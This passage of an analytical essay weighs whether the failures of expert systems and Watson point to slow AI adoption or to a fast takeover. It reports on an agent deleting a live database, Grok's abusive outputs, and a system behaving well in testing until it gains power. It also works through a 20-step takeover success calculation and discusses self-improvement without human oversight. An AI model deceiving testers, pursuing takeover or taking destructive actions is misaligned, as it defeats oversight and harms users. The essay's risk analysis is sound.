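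There is also a strong case that the gap is closing. Newer models handle rewording modestly better, and Rabanser and colleagues think the clearer gains in calibration and safety suggest that developers worked on them deliberately. If they are right, developers may be able to improve consistency too, now that researchers can measure it. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example of a measured weakness disappearing quickly.

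Intentions are harder to measure, because often only the user knows what they meant. If an AI grader stands in for the user, a model can learn to do what the grader scores highly, even when the user meant something else. Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, though this is a reviewer's impression, not a controlled comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of OpenAI's own alignment tests, so if the users are right, it got worse at something those tests do not measure.

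## What the precedents imply for forecasts of AI takeover and of slow adoption

Some forecasters expect AI systems to escape human control within a few years. Others expect AI to change the world over decades, because putting it to dependable use is slow. The history of expert systems and Watson looks like support for the slower forecast. The argument has five steps:

1. Expert systems and Watson did well in tests before anyone could rely on them.
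2. Making such systems reliable took years, and in most cases nobody managed it.
3. Today's agents also do well in tests, and people cannot yet rely on them for unsupervised work.
4. Agents will therefore need many years to become reliable.
5. Until then, people will not trust agents with important work, so both the benefits and the dangers of AI will arrive slowly.

Steps 1 to 3 are broadly true. Steps 4 and 5 are predictions, and the old cases alone cannot support them.

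### The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their main precedents are a hospital program for detecting sepsis, self-driving cars and the electrification of factories, and they do not mention expert systems or Watson.

The sepsis program came from Epic, whose records system MD Anderson adopted in 2016. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. This predicted sepsis well in old records, but on a ward the program had to raise the alarm before a doctor had acted. The program is a better precedent for language models than MYCIN because it learned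 from data and the people testing it overlooked the problem.

Self-driving cars took much longer to become dependable than their early progress suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any person at chess within hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop: better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied data for better software. This took over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and companies could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap". They expect it to slow down agents that book travel or serve customers too, although mistakes there do less harm.

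Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. The delay had little to do with whether the electrical equipment worked.

The slow forecast does not depend on reliability alone. Narayanan's slides on the essay list it as one of several speed limits, along with learning curves, safety, organisational change and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They add that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. By the same reasoning, they would probably still expect decades of adjustment if agents became perfectly reliable next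 year. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on why AI has had so little effect on the economy, also puts the difficulty of redesigning work first among the plausible explanations.

Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July. He cited the Princeton measurements, in which reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points in about 24 months. He argued that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and working without human oversight. A coding agent whose work a programmer reviews, for example, lacks the third.

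Narayanan also said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had written that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. The newer wording is a larger concession to people who expect a fast takeover, although Narayanan still doubts that anything a company achieves in a laboratory would suddenly transform the world outside it.

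### Doctors who did not wait for their hospitals

The best-known fast scenario is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI companies use AI to speed up their own research until the resulting systems far surpass people, and humanity may lose control of them.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that summer, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis program, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT. The paper cites a study from about 2024 in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

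This is a good objection to using MYCIN and Watson for Oncology as guides to how quickly people will start using AI, since both programs needed a hospital's cooperation. But a doctor who asks a chatbot whether a plan has any obvious faults is not relying on it much. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction about an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a politician's adviser could get the basis of a major policy from a single session.

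In a critique from May 2026, oliviahelens concedes more to the slow view and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what the technology will eventually be able to do, and a change that takes decades can still be unlike any before it.

The adopters that matter most in the AI 2027 scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so the scenario does not depend on hospitals changing quickly.

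### A small sample of failures

Of MYCIN, INTERNIST-I, XCON, MD Anderson's program and Watson for Oncology, only XCON became dependable. If these five were a random sample of all the AI systems that ever did well in a test, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share that never become dependable would run from 28 percent to over 99 percent.

These precedents are a biased sample, because people remember MYCIN and Watson for their disappointing later history, while a program that works well for years tends to lose the name "AI". Gill's survey of commercial expert systems is a fairer sample, and about a third of those systems were still thriving in 1992. The time needed to become useful also varies widely. XCON took a couple of years and needed constant maintenance after that, while self-driving cars took over two decades, so nobody can predict from these cases when agents will become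 reliable.

Another objection is that AI may belong in a different category from earlier technologies. According to oliviahelens, those technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking. The argument from failed predictions of sudden change would also, if taken to its limit, rule out any change larger than those people have already seen.

Chess is one of oliviahelens's examples. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 Levy predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won by only 4–2 and lost the rematch the following year. Levy's experience was a good guide for a long time and then stopped being one. The example also gives some support to the slow view, since 29 years passed between the bet and Kasparov's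 defeat.

The AI Futures Project argues that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to behave as if it were absent, and uses the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers," who extrapolated the rising number of cases, from "base-raters," who relied on the fact that the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers turned out to be right. One case cannot show that extrapolation is generally better. The AI Futures Project does not claim that it is, and mentions the comet scare of 1910 as a possible counterexample.

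Precedents are most useful when there is no better evidence, but researchers have now measured agents directly. The Princeton group found that reliability was improving slowly, while by METR's figures the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew about 100-fold in three years. These results suggest somewhat different forecasts, but both are better evidence about the next few years than MYCIN is.

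### What an 80 percent success rate is worth

Suppose an AI company asks an agent to make 1,000 small pieces of software run faster, and each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. A free automatic test shows whether the new version is faster and still gives the right results. If the new version fails the test, the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the agent will finish about 992 of the 1,000 pieces (1 - 0.2³ = 0.992), using an average of 1.24 attempts each.

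A hospital then asks an agent with the same success rate to choose treatments for 1,000 patients. No test shows whether a choice is right, and a patient who gets the wrong drug cannot start again. About 200 patients get the wrong treatment, and their doctors do not know which ones. The hospital could ask for three answers for each patient before treating anyone and follow the majority. If each answer is either right or wrong and the errors are independent, about 104 patients would still get the wrong treatment.

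| | Software with a free test | Treatments without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 800 | 800 |
| Right after up to three attempts, or by majority of three | 992 | 896 |
| Failures that people know about | 8 | 0 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 0 | 104 |

The test is more useful than the retries because real attempts are often not independent. If the agent always failed on the same 200 pieces of software, retrying would not help, but the test would still identify those 200, and engineers could do them by hand. The hospital, with no such test, would not know which 200 treatments were wrong.

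A commenter on the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that people need a higher success rate when they cannot easily verify the result and when failure has serious consequences. Narayanan had made a similar observation about products in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra. He said that agents that research a question were more useful than agents that shop, because writing a report does not involve costly actions in the real world.

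An AI company can get a lot of work out of an agent that is too unreliable for a hospital to use unsupervised. This is the main reason the failures of MYCIN and Watson for Oncology are weak evidence against a fast takeover, which would start with research inside AI companies.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The AI 2027 team expected in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would begin within two to ten years. They argue that most barriers to adoption are absent inside AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use their latest models.

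Some research is harder to check than the software in the example, though. A failed full-scale training run wastes a great deal of money and time, and there is no automatic test for which idea to pursue. Narayanan expects self-improvement to help much less with creativity than with speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. The proportions may differ in research, but the parts AI cannot speed up will limit the overall gain in the same way.

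Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on most of its measures. An exception is WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Progress there has been steady. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. If so, some of the recent acceleration may depend on the tools and repeated attempts that a laboratory can provide.

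Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

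A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements may be true, since a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep up the same pace if each advance is harder to find than the last. The October report is better evidence because it included measurements, but it is a month older, and a month can matter in this field.

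OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each point in a text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent.

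This is a large change, but the data do not show that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. On this account, OpenAI also had enough spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession. Such a backlog would eventually run out, so this explanation will be less plausible if loss is still falling at the new rate in late 2027. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

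Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. He attributes most of the difference to o3's additional reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss data. To explain this mismatch, researchers at METR hypothesise that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

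A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Efficiency is easy to measure, so AI should help there first on both Narayanan's view and that of *AI 2027*. But Narayanan argues that better AI would still have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years. *AI 2027* says that a sufficiently capable system could remove some of these obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. No expert system was capable enough to test either claim.

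### Unreliable systems can still do harm

Step 5 assumes that people will wait until AI is reliable before giving it important work. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility. They add that careless companies tend to lose. Among self-driving firms, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence.

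However, companies do not always wait for evidence that an AI system is reliable before releasing it. After an untested update in the summer of 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and the AI Futures Project notes that millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health before any independent safety evaluation had appeared.

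Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain why companies may not lose business over such mistakes. After a car crash, it is usually clear which product failed, but tracing a social harm to a particular social network is very hard. Harm from a chatbot's medical advice seems similarly hard to trace, because a patient who gets worse may never learn that the advice was wrong. Slow adoption by hospitals would not protect patients who get advice directly from a chatbot.

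Unreliability offers some protection against a deliberate takeover. Suppose a takeover required 20 steps, and each had to work the first time because a failure would alert people. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success at each step would complete all 20 about 1 percent of the time. With a 95 percent chance at each step, it would complete them 36 percent of the time, and with a 99 percent chance, 82 percent of the time. The protection therefore shrinks quickly as agents become more reliable. It also depends on people noticing the failures, since an agent that can fail unnoticed can try again. An accident may need only one step, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

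The robot example has another weakness. Early tests eliminate only the systems that misbehave during testing, so a system that behaved well until it had gained enough power would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and they point out that developers have the advantage of examining a system from the inside. Their confidence may be justified, but MYCIN and Watson provide no evidence for it, because neither could have deceived its testers.

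AI companies can fairly easily test whether a new model predicts text better or runs faster, but it is much harder to test whether the model will do what its developers intend in situations they have not tried. Agents that are dependable only where they can check their work could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because so much about alignment is still uncertain. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hold back. If developers went ahead anyway, the gap between capability and reliability could make a takeover more likely.
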